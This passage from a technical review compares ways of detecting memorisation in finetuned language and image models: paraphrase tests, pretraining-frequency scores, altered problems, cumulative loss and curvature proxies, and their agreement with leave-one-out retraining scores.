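| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harder | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harder | 75% | 69% |

A drop of 6 percentage points on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers. The loss is net because rewording also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

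The test is weak evidence of memorisation. Navarro Carranza inspected paraphrases and found that some had added or lost information, despite automatic checks. If about one paraphrase in twelve had become unanswerable, that could explain most of a six-point drop. The study also didn't check whether the questions were in the models' pretraining data. The test could also miss memorisation, because the options never changed and a model that had memorised which one was correct could still pass.

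### Tracing wrong tokens to the pretraining data

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in a model's written solution where recall causes an error. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose pretraining data researchers can search.

For each token $x$ in a reasoning step, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates, $x_1, \dots, x_{20}$, and calculated

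$$\text{local score}(x) = \rho\big(\{P(x_i \mid \text{context})\},\ \{f(w\,x_i)\}\big).$$

Here $w$ is the text just before the token, $f$ counts how often the pretraining data contains $w$ followed by the candidate, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The score is 1 if the model ranks the candidates in exactly the same order as their frequencies. Two similar scores use words, either from the question or from the model's earlier output, that often appear near the candidate in the pretraining data.

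In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list of fruit. It appears six times, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for the "5" was 0.81, and the other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The model seems to have produced a common phrase instead of the result of a count.

Li and colleagues used another model to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. On GSM8K test problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. The scores also helped to locate errors, since the highest-scoring token in the GSM8K problems was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a random token.

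But "memorisation" here means following the frequencies in the pretraining data, which a model can do without having stored any particular problem. Following them can also help, because common continuations are often right. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on the original problems, but lower scores on altered problems with unusual numbers. So the method can suggest why a step went wrong, but a high score alone doesn't show that the model is reciting.

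### Recall in the model's own words

A model that gives a correct solution in different words from the target trace may still have memorised it, because the model may have stored other solutions to the same problem. Popular problems appear on the web many times, with different explanations. A model that was trained on Natalia's problem in pretraining could recall one of these explanations, or a blend of several, and still give the GSM8K trace a fairly high perplexity. The recalled answer would then count towards pre-memorisation accuracy as if the model had solved the problem.

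Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of recall in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of a benchmark problem. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. It then reasoned to the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1 8B made up a different question.

The table gives results for prompts containing the first 60% of each problem. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the LiveMathBench problems come from a newer version released in May 2025.

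| Problems | Model | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1 8B | 0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems are a control, because if Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed some of those too. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

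Many of Qwen's recalled answers came with coherent reasoning, and some with valid Python code, so a well-written solution doesn't show that the model worked out the answer. A model that recalls an answer may still be able to work it out, and Qwen did better than Llama on complete questions from LiveMathBench.

These were benchmark problems, not finetuning data, but MATH's training problems have been public for as long as its test problems. A developer who finetunes Qwen on those training problems might see high accuracy from the start and mistake it for skill. This is less of a concern for Kang and colleagues' results on MATH, because they used Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, and Llama3.1 8B, which is closely related to Llama3 8B, could complete few of the problems.

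Training can also bring out knowledge that a model already has. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic, which the model couldn't have seen before. They conclude that the training made memorised answers easier to retrieve. Supervised finetuning works differently but could have a similar effect, in which case some of the early rise in accuracy would come from recalling answers seen in pretraining.

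*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for finetuning data in programming. It compares two base models with their finetuned versions on two code datasets. For each example, it averages the negative log-probability of the 20% of tokens that the model found least likely. A low value means that the model gave even these tokens a fairly high probability. The values for the base and finetuned models overlapped substantially, so the base models already predicted much of the data well.

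For comparison, Wang and colleagues used fictional author profiles that the base models couldn't have seen. The profiles were much less predictable, but code follows stricter conventions than biography, so a model might predict new code well too. Code written after the base models' training would have been a better comparison.

Wang and colleagues also removed the 10% of one dataset that the base model seemed to know best, and finetuned on the rest. The resulting model solved substantially more test problems on its first attempt. They argue that finetuning settles on a poor solution when the model has already strongly memorised some of the examples. Another possible explanation is that the removed examples were so easy that they took training away from more useful ones.

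Altered problems deal with prior exposure better than the other methods, provided the alterations are new. GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, is public, so later models may have trained on it. Generating variants with new numbers is safer than reusing the published ones.

### When probes disagree about the same model

Different measures of memorisation can lead to different conclusions, even for text that a model can only memorise. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce made-up labels containing random characters. They then finetuned it on unrelated data and tested how much of the memorised text remained. They measured the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the target text and the loss on the 13 tokens that encode the random characters. They also checked whether the model reproduced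 the label when always choosing the most likely token.

| Unrelated data | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, random characters | Labels reproduced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |
| Screenshots, after too little training on the labels | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% |

In the first row, almost all the damage was to the last random token, which fell outside the 20-token window. In the second, about 99% of the change in the window came from the ordinary words before the label, so the model had forgotten nothing that mattered. The cause of the third disagreement is unclear. The model had never learned to reproduce those labels, and the loss may have dropped only because the model was adapting to their format.

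Fan and colleagues chose these cases after seeing results from 34 experimental settings, with one main model and three runs per setting. The cases show that probes can disagree, but not how often they do. The losses are tiny in the first two rows, where the model had memorised the labels almost perfectly.

A similar disagreement could arise with the perplexity of a target trace, because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a 50-token trace has a perplexity of 1.02, and the probability of its final token, 72, falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The perplexity rises only to about 1.07. With a threshold of 1.2, the model would still count as copying the solution, even though it would now usually get the answer wrong.

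A model's output depends on how a researcher samples it, which weakens the case for judging the model by its output alone. In the first row of the table, the model failed to reproduce a label in 7 of 60 cases when it had one attempt, and in only 2 of 60 when it had 16.

### Altered problems may be harder

A model may fail an altered problem because the alteration made the problem harder. Li and colleagues changed the numbers in GSM8K test problems by making them larger, turning them into decimals or writing them in base 2, and OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Their rule for larger numbers could turn the 48 in Natalia's problem into 641, which would mean she sold 320.5 clips in May.

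To judge how much of the drop came from the arithmetic, the same researchers also gave the model the bare formulas from the solutions, with no story to interpret. Changing the numbers in these formulas lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 39.3%, a drop of about 50 points, compared with 56 for the full problems. Most of the loss on the full problems could therefore come from harder calculation rather than a failure to understand the problem.

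Arithmetic may depend partly on memory. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a 2025 paper, describes an edit to model weights that cut performance at reciting memorised text to between 3% and 16% of its original level. The edited models kept 95% to 106% of their performance on logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics. A model might know how to solve Natalia's problem and still fail the altered version because it handles 641 less reliably than 48.

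Xie and colleagues took more care over difficulty, though they claim only to have kept it roughly the same. Their results on unseen puzzles suggest that inconsistency isn't always caused by memorisation. Models sometimes solved an unseen puzzle and then failed a changed version of it, although they had no stored answer to either. For three-person puzzles, the consistency ratio was about the same on training and unseen puzzles, so inconsistency on those training puzzles is poor evidence that the models had memorised them. For five and eight people, the models were less consistent on training puzzles than on unseen ones, as we would expect if they had memorised the training puzzles.

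As with unfamiliar openings, the obvious control is to make the same changes to unseen problems. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 60% on training problems and from 70% to 60% on unseen ones. The 10-point drop on unseen problems reflects added difficulty or general fragility, and the other 30 points of the drop on training problems reflect having trained on the originals. But the generalisation gap, the difference in accuracy between the original training problems and the unseen ones, is also 30 points. So here too the method is worth using only for individual problems, where separating difficulty from memorisation is hardest.

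Without such controls, a test can suggest memorisation that didn't happen. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test on models for tables of data that appeared to distinguish training examples from unseen ones. After correcting for difficulty, the researchers found that in many cases the signal came from differences between the two sets that existed before finetuning.

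### The choice of alteration

A researcher could change Natalia's name, change the number of friends, or replace "half as many" with "twice as many". A model might pass one of these tests and fail another, and there is no general rule for choosing which test shows whether it can solve the original problem. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, changing both the logic and the wording could raise the memorisation score further. The score therefore depends on the alteration as well as the model.

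Alterations can also make a problem easier. One of Li and colleagues' tasks was to capitalise book titles. In the version meant to be harder, the model had to capitalise only the last word, and its accuracy with written reasoning rose from 26.7% to 53.1%.

Good alterations also take work to design, and the work varies by task. A program can solve any knights and knaves puzzle, so recomputing the answer is trivial. For word problems, someone has to identify the numbers and write code for the solution. It's less clear what a small change to an essay question or a long proof would be. Retraining only requires a way to grade answers to the original problem.

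A developer can make the choice of changes less arbitrary by picking ones that users are likely to make and reporting each result separately. For a mathematics tutor, changing the numbers and names in a problem matters much more than switching to base 2.

### What a failure leaves unexplained

Suppose a finetuned model answers 72 on the original problem but gets the 60-friend version wrong. It may have memorised the answer in finetuning or pretraining, or learned a shortcut that happens to work for 48. A developer would respond differently to each cause. Training for fewer epochs might prevent the model from memorising an answer in finetuning, but it can't remove one memorised in pretraining.

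When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles in their puzzles so that knights lie, models solved almost none of them, and Llama3 8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty, and they treat the result as a reference point rather than a main measure. The score may mostly reflect how the word "knight" is used outside the puzzles, rather than the heavy memorisation of training puzzles that a score of 0.8 would normally suggest.

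They also tried to predict which training puzzles a model would solve consistently. A classifier using Llama3 8B's internal states reached an AUC of 0.70 on three-person puzzles. Given one puzzle the model solved consistently and one it didn't, the classifier would rank the consistently solved one higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. States from the finetuned model worked better than states from the base model, which suggests that finetuning had some influence on which puzzles were solved consistently, but doesn't identify what in the training data made the difference.

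A model that fails an altered problem may still be able to solve it. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes a direction in the internal states of four models that separates reasoning questions from recall questions. Strengthening this direction raised accuracy on both GSM8K and the GSM-Symbolic variants without retraining, so the models could evidently solve some variants that they had been getting wrong.

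Finding the cause in training requires comparing models whose training differed in a known way. *Memory Dial* (2026) proposes training families of models that differ only in a setting that controls the pressure to memorise, then testing each on the same altered problems. This would require multiple training runs, which testing a finished model was supposed to avoid.

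## Do records of one run match retraining, example by example?

Several research groups have looked for a quantity that a single training run already produces and that gives each example roughly the score it would get from retraining. Most of the tests use image classifiers, because new measures can be compared with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On those datasets, the best single-run proxies rank examples in roughly the same order as retraining does. It's much less clear whether pre-memorisation accuracy does the same for worked solutions, and its good average results don't show that it does.

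### Learning time, loss, gradients and curvature

The proxies all rely on the observation that models tend to learn typical examples early, because other examples teach the same thing, and odd or mislabelled ones late, because the shared patterns don't fit them.

The simplest proxy is learning time, which researchers define in different ways. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the training iteration from which the model classifies an example correctly for the rest of the run. Others use the first epoch with a correct answer. These definitions can give very different learning times. Suppose a model's answers on one image over twelve epochs, numbered from 0, are wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right. The image is learned at epoch 9 by the first definition and at epoch 3 by the second.

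Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, avoid picking a moment by adding up the loss over the whole run. If $\ell(w_t, z_i)$ is the loss on example $z_i$ when the model has weights $w_t$, the cumulative sample loss over $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{CSL}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(w_t, z_i).$$

This invented example tracks the loss on two CIFAR-100 photographs during training, one of an ordinary bus and one of a bus seen from an odd angle. An untrained model gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so both losses start at $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

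| Example | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (final) | Sum of steps 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Odd bus | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15.3 |

The two buses have almost the same final loss, so the finished model shows little difference between them, but their summed losses differ by a factor of nearly three. If learning time is the first step at which the correct label has a probability above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69), it is 1 for the ordinary bus and 4 for the odd one.

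For their proofs, Ravikumar and colleagues define learning time through the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the pixels:

$$T_i = \min\left\{T : \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\|\nabla_{x_i}\ell(w_t, z_i)\right\|^2 \le \tau\right\}.$$

An example counts as learned once the squared size of this gradient, averaged since the start of training, falls to a threshold $\tau$. A later paper by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (ICLR 2026), uses the gradient itself as a proxy. Its cumulative sample gradient sums, over training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. These gradients rise, peak and then decline, and so does the size of the model's weights. The researchers use this to stop training early, when the weights are largest, without a held-out set.

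Input loss curvature, which Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The curvature at one epoch is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, and the proxy averages this over all epochs. Calculating $H$ in full would be very expensive, so Garg and colleagues use the identity

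$$\mathrm{tr}(H^2) = \mathbb{E}_v\|Hv\|^2, \qquad Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x + hv) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h},$$

where $v$ is a random vector of $+1$s and $-1$s and $h$ is a small number. In practice, they nudge the image in a random direction, compare the gradient before and after, square the size of the difference, and average over several directions. A high value means that the loss surface bends sharply around the image, as we might expect where a model has stored an exception in the middle of a region with a different label. (In their survey of memorisation and trustworthy machine learning, Li and colleagues write this measure with derivatives with respect to the model's weights, which is a different quantity.)

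Curvature and input gradients can't be applied directly to text, because words can't change by tiny amounts. A researcher would have to calculate them using the vectors that represent the words inside the model. Loss is easy to use, since finetuning already calculates it for every target trace.

### What the theorems bound

Ravikumar and colleagues link cumulative loss to the leave-one-out memorisation score through learning time. Averaging over a group of examples and over the randomness of training, they prove that

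$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}_i] \le \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[T_i] + \frac{\beta}{L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[T_i] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}_i] - \xi}{L},$$

which together give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}_i] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}_i] - \xi + \beta}{L}.$$

The proofs make these assumptions:

- Training uses stochastic gradient descent, with gradient estimates that are correct on average and have limited noise.
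- The gradient with respect to the weights changes at a limited rate as the weights move.
- The loss lies between 0 and $L$. For the usual classification loss, which has no upper limit, the inequalities hold with $L = 1$.
- The procedure has uniform stability $\beta$.

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate, the gradient noise and the threshold $\tau$. The comparison between groups assumes that $\kappa$ is the same for every group. The offset $\xi$ brings the cumulative loss into the right range.

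The inequalities give only an upper limit on memorisation. If a group's cumulative loss is low enough, its average memorisation must be low too. A high cumulative loss raises the limit, but the group's average memorisation may still be far below it. Suppose a model learns to handle percentages only in its fourth epoch, from hundreds of problems. Each of those problems will have a high cumulative loss, but removing any one of them would make no difference, so their leave-one-out scores are close to 0. A problem that the model never learns also has a high cumulative loss and a leave-one-out score near 0.

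They also apply only to averages, so even a tight bound wouldn't clear an individual problem.

How tight is the bound? The proof defines the offset as the same sum shifted by one step, $\xi = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(w_{t+1}, z_i)\big]$. When we subtract it, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}_i] - \xi = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w_0, z_i) - \ell(w_T, z_i)].$$

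So the theorem limits a group's average memorisation by how far its loss fell between the start and end of training, whatever happened in between. If each bus in the table stands for a group of similar images, the limit is 4.6 for the ordinary buses and 4.5 for the odd ones. We would expect the odd buses to have the higher limit, but neither limit is informative, since no score can exceed 1. To compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues use the smallest offset of any group, here 1.0, for all of them. The limits are then 4.6 for the ordinary buses and 14.3 for the odd ones, so they rise with cumulative loss, but both are still far above 1.

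The bound is somewhat informative when the loss starts low, which could happen in finetuning. If a pretrained model already gives the correct answers to a group of problems with a loss of about 0.1, that loss can fall by at most about 0.1, so the group's average memorisation score is at most about 0.1 plus the stability term.

The stability term is itself a problem, because a procedure that fits whatever answers it receives has the worst possible uniform stability, which makes $\beta/L$ about 1 and the limit useless. Ravikumar and colleagues show that one can instead assume a model trained without an example has, on average, no higher loss on it than an untrained model. That is reasonable for a whole dataset, but it fails for mislabelled examples, which one would most like to identify. If someone labels a bus "baby", an untrained model gives that label a probability of 0.01, while a good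 model trained without the image might give it 0.0001. The loss is then 9.2, compared with 4.6 for the untrained model.

The theorems give a reason to expect some relationship, but we need measurements to justify using these proxies. Ravikumar and colleagues grouped images into bins and plotted the bin averages. The points lay close to a straight line, so they infer that the bounds are probably tight. But a bound that is ten times too high everywhere would also produce a straight line. In a bin of 500 images, averaging also shrinks random differences between individual images by a factor of about 22, so the averages can lie close to a line even if predictions for single images are poor.

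### Low loss from a shortcut

A model can also reach a low loss early by relying on a misleading cue, such as an image's background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear in front of land. They recorded a network's outputs on full images, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone, and found that the network learned from the backgrounds much faster than from the birds.

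In a simplified model, they prove when this happens. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the background and the bird as signals. If $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, then early in training the loss is below $\log 2$ for every example whose background matches the label and above $\log 2$ for every example whose background clashes with it, however easy or hard the bird is to recognise. Any score that rises with the loss, including cumulative loss, will therefore mostly reflect the background.

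Word problems could have the same trouble. If most training problems that contain "half as many" ask for a total, a model might learn to multiply the first number by one and a half, which turns 48 into 72. Natalia's problem would then have a low cumulative loss, and also a low leave-one-out score because the model could learn the shortcut from the other problems. The proxy and retraining would agree, but neither would reveal the shortcut, while testing the model with "half as many" changed to "a third as many" would.

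### Why cosine similarity flatters

Garg and colleagues, and later Ravikumar and colleagues, report agreement mainly as cosine similarity, which treats the two sets of scores as vectors $a$ and $b$ and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

When no score is negative, the two score vectors point in broadly the same direction whatever the scores are. If three examples have true scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a proxy gives them 3, 2 and 1, the cosine similarity is $10/14 \approx 0.71$, even though the proxy reverses the order and the rank correlation is −1.

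We can write the cosine in terms of the Pearson correlation $r$, which subtracts the means before comparing:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1 + r\,c_a c_b}{\sqrt{(1 + c_a^2)(1 + c_b^2)}},$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the standard deviations divided by the means. If the scores vary little compared with their averages, $c_a$ and $c_b$ are small and the cosine is close to 1 for any $r$. With both at 0.25, two completely unrelated sets of scores have a cosine of 0.94.

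The problem is worst for the most memorised examples, since their scores are all high. If those scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, a proxy that gives every image the same number has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with them.

### Agreement on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Ravikumar and colleagues also report Pearson correlations, which are more informative than cosine similarities. The table gives cosine similarity first and Pearson correlation second, both against Feldman and Zhang's scores. Forgetting frequency is how often the model gets an example wrong after getting it right.

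| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.12 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.15 |
| Input loss curvature | 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.05 |
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.21 |

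Cumulative loss has the best Pearson correlation of the four proxies in every column. A correlation of 0.79 is substantial for a measure that needs only a single run. A linear fit to the proxy explains about 62% of the variance in the scores, compared with 41% on ImageNet.

Among the most memorised images, the cosine similarities rise but the correlations fall sharply. On ImageNet, cumulative loss has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the scores of the top 50,000 images but a correlation of only 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variance in those scores. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens when the examples cover a narrower range, but cumulative loss can still hardly rank the images within that group.

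The figures also vary between experiments. Garg and colleagues, using a different network, report higher cosines for curvature than those in the table: 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Without weight decay, these fell to 0.73 and 0.66. For cumulative loss on all of CIFAR-100 with the Inception network, Ravikumar and colleagues report a cosine of 0.87 in their main results but 0.70 in an appendix. With another network, VGG16, the cosine was 0.61 for all images and 1.00 for the 5,000 most memorised.

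*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* compared the iteration at which a model learned each example for good with the example's score from Feldman and Zhang's subset method. The Pearson correlation was 0.81 and the Spearman rank correlation 0.83. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.62. Ignoring ties, the two measures therefore agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs. The researchers also calculated the original leave-one-out score for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found that the subset method tracked it closely. Li and colleagues cite a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between the number of epochs in which a model classified an example correctly, which is also recorded in a single run, and the consistency score, which requires retraining many models.

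A developer who uses learning time to judge which of two CIFAR-100 images the model memorised more will be wrong about one time in five. Sampling error in the retraining scores can't explain much of this, at least when the scores come from Feldman and Zhang's own 4,000 models, where the typical error is at most about 0.035. Much of the disagreement probably comes from randomness in the single run and from the proxies measuring something slightly different from what the retraining scores measure.

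### Where proxies and retraining part ways

Some disagreements arise from pairs of duplicate images with conflicting labels. Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay and found that 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs, such as the same photograph labelled "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. Feldman and Zhang's scores did not single out these images. Garg and colleagues suggest this is because the thousands of models behind the scores stopped training before they had memorised everything, and because leaving out random subsets works badly when an image has a duplicate.

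A rough calculation shows how the second reason could work. Suppose we want the score of the copy labelled "girl". A model trained on both copies can give the photograph only one label, so it predicts "girl" about half the time. A model trained on this copy alone always predicts "girl". With 70% subsets, the first case occurs 70% of the time, so the average is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$. Models that didn't train on this copy rarely predict "girl", so the score is about 0.65, high but well short of the top. Curvature puts the same image near the very top because the two labels pull the loss surface in opposite directions at one point. Neither result is a mistake, since the two scores measure different things.

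Cumulative loss is very good at finding mislabelled images. When Ravikumar and colleagues replaced 1% to 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100 with random wrong ones, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher cumulative loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 99% of the time. For learning time, the first epoch with a correct answer, the figure was about 52%, little better than guessing. But mislabelled images are extreme cases. A measure can separate them from ordinary images almost perfectly and still be poor at ranking unusual but correctly labelled images, which a developer would want to keep.

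Ravikumar and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Lukasik and colleagues showed most proxies miss properties of the true memorisation scores, such as bimodality. Feldman and Zhang's scores cluster at both ends of the scale because models trained without an example tend to get it either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Many proxies give a smoother distribution, with no natural cutoff between memorised and unmemorised examples.

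Ravikumar and colleagues reply that cumulative loss does have two peaks, but the histograms they point to show learning time. They describe their histograms of cumulative loss as long-tailed. The reply therefore supports learning time but not cumulative loss, the measure they recommend.

Bimodality matters less for ranking than it might seem, because stretching a proxy's scale can change the shape of its histogram without changing the order of any two examples. Shuffling Feldman and Zhang's scores at random among the images would also leave the histogram unchanged, but it would make each image's score meaningless.

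*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also compared distributions on CIFAR-100. Its measure is how accurately a network can predict a random label assigned to each image, averaged over 50 runs. The values formed a single bell-shaped peak, unlike the leave-one-out scores. The researchers argue that the leave-one-out score measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the model can classify an image it hasn't seen. This is true for an example that the model always gets right after training on it, since the score is then one minus the accuracy without it. That helps explain why measures of difficulty such as learning time do so well. It also means that, for such examples, retraining and pre-memorisation accuracy both estimate how well the model would do without having trained on them.

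### Predicting from a partly trained language model

The closest test on language models is *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, which tries to predict what a model will memorise. The researchers finetuned three models with about seven billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma) on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, computing the loss only on the answer token. They paused training when the median loss had fallen by 95%, which happened less than halfway through the single epoch. By then the models could handle the easy questions but had not yet memorised those they would memorise later.

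The predictors tested at this checkpoint included the loss and pointwise sliced mutual information. The latter measures how well the model's internal state for a question fits the labelled answer, given the states and answers of other questions. A question with a poor fit is an outlier, which the model will probably have to memorise.

The reference measure was LiRA, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. It requires retraining, in this case 100 "shadow" models on random subsets:

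1. Measure how confidently each shadow model answers the question.
2. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the question and another to the values from models that didn't.
3. Divide the height of the first curve by that of the second at the value for the model under test.

The researchers counted a question as memorised if the natural logarithm of this ratio was at least 4, which means the model's behaviour was at least about 55 times as likely if it had trained on the question.

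With Gemma on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, mutual information had an AUC of 77.6% and the loss had 77.2%. AUC here is the chance of ranking a memorised question above an unmemorised one. On average over five combinations of model and dataset, mutual information with the recommended cut-off identified 65.8% of memorised questions and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others.

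The method is less reliable than those error rates suggest, because memorisation by this definition was rare. For Llama 2 on MMLU, only 2.8% of questions were memorised. If the average error rates applied there, the method would flag about 184 of the 280 memorised questions in a set of 10,000, along with about 2,265 others, so only 7.5% of the flagged questions would be memorised. That may be acceptable for warning a developer about possible privacy leaks, which is the researchers' purpose, but it's too unreliable for deciding whether a single question was memorised.

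LiRA isn't quite the leave-one-out score, either. The researchers compared LiRA's success rate over many models with leave-one-out scores and found Spearman correlations between 0.75 and 0.88. Agreement was best for strongly memorised questions. These comparisons used models trained for ten epochs instead of one. A prediction that agrees imperfectly with LiRA could agree even less well with leave-one-out scores.

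The result supports part of the reasoning behind pre-memorisation accuracy, because an example's difficulty early in a run helps predict whether the model will memorise it later. But the answers were single tokens, so the experiment couldn't test whether accuracy before the model copies a worked solution shows how well it would do without that solution.

### Right on average, wrong for every problem

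Errors in pre-memorisation accuracy can cancel out in the average, and in principle they could even reverse the order of the problems. In this invented example, a finished model answers all four problems correctly every time:

| Problem | Accuracy when trained without it | Pre-memorisation accuracy | True leave-one-out score | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
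| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both accuracies average 0.5, so pre-memorisation accuracy predicts the average exactly, but it puts every pair of problems in the wrong order. This might happen if problem A has a formulaic solution that counts as copied from the start, and the model has memorised the final number for problem D.

Kang and colleagues' high $R^2$ values can't rule this out, because each checkpoint contributes only an average. Shuffling the pre-memorisation accuracies among the problems at every checkpoint would leave every $R^2$ unchanged. Their experiment with altered openings makes a complete reversal unlikely, since problems with high pre-memorisation accuracy held up better. But the experiment compared broad groups of problems, and a model that can still solve a problem after the opening "We know that" might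 not have been able to solve it without training.

Research on image generators has found this gap between averages and individual examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on datasets of different sizes. They generated 10,000 images at a time and counted how many were near-copies of training images. Average loss curvature on training images rose as copying increased. On photographs of faces, it began to diverge from the average on held-out images just as copying began to rise sharply. Held-out loss didn't reveal the change, because it kept falling in their ImageNet experiments. But once a model was copying heavily, the curvature of an individual face didn't predict how often the model copied it.

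Two single-run proxies can disagree about which example is more memorised. In the four-epoch record given earlier, pre-memorisation accuracy was 0.7 for Natalia's problem and 0.1 for the compound interest problem, which makes Natalia's problem much the less memorised. Adding up the logarithms of the perplexities in the same record gives a cumulative loss per token of about 0.97 for Natalia's trace and 0.90 for the compound interest trace, which makes Natalia's problem slightly the more memorised. The proxies disagree because the loss on a target trace depends on its wording, while pre-memorisation accuracy depends on the final answer. Image labels have no such distinction, so the good agreement between cumulative loss and retraining on them may not hold for worked solutions.

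### A test on worked solutions

Kang and colleagues did not compare pre-memorisation accuracy with leave-one-out scores. That comparison would require leave-one-out scores for a finetuned reasoning model, and the searches described earlier found no study from 2025 or 2026 that computes them. The evidence covered here therefore does not show whether the two measures agree.

The experiment itself would be fairly simple to design, using GSM8K and a model whose pretraining data researchers can search:

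1. Finetune the model 200 times, each time on a random half of the training problems. Keep close variants of a problem together, so that a run includes either all of them or none.
2. In every run, save a checkpoint after each epoch and record accuracy and perplexity on the problems in that run's half.
3. For each problem, average the final accuracy of the roughly 100 runs that left it out. The standard error of this average is at most about 0.05.
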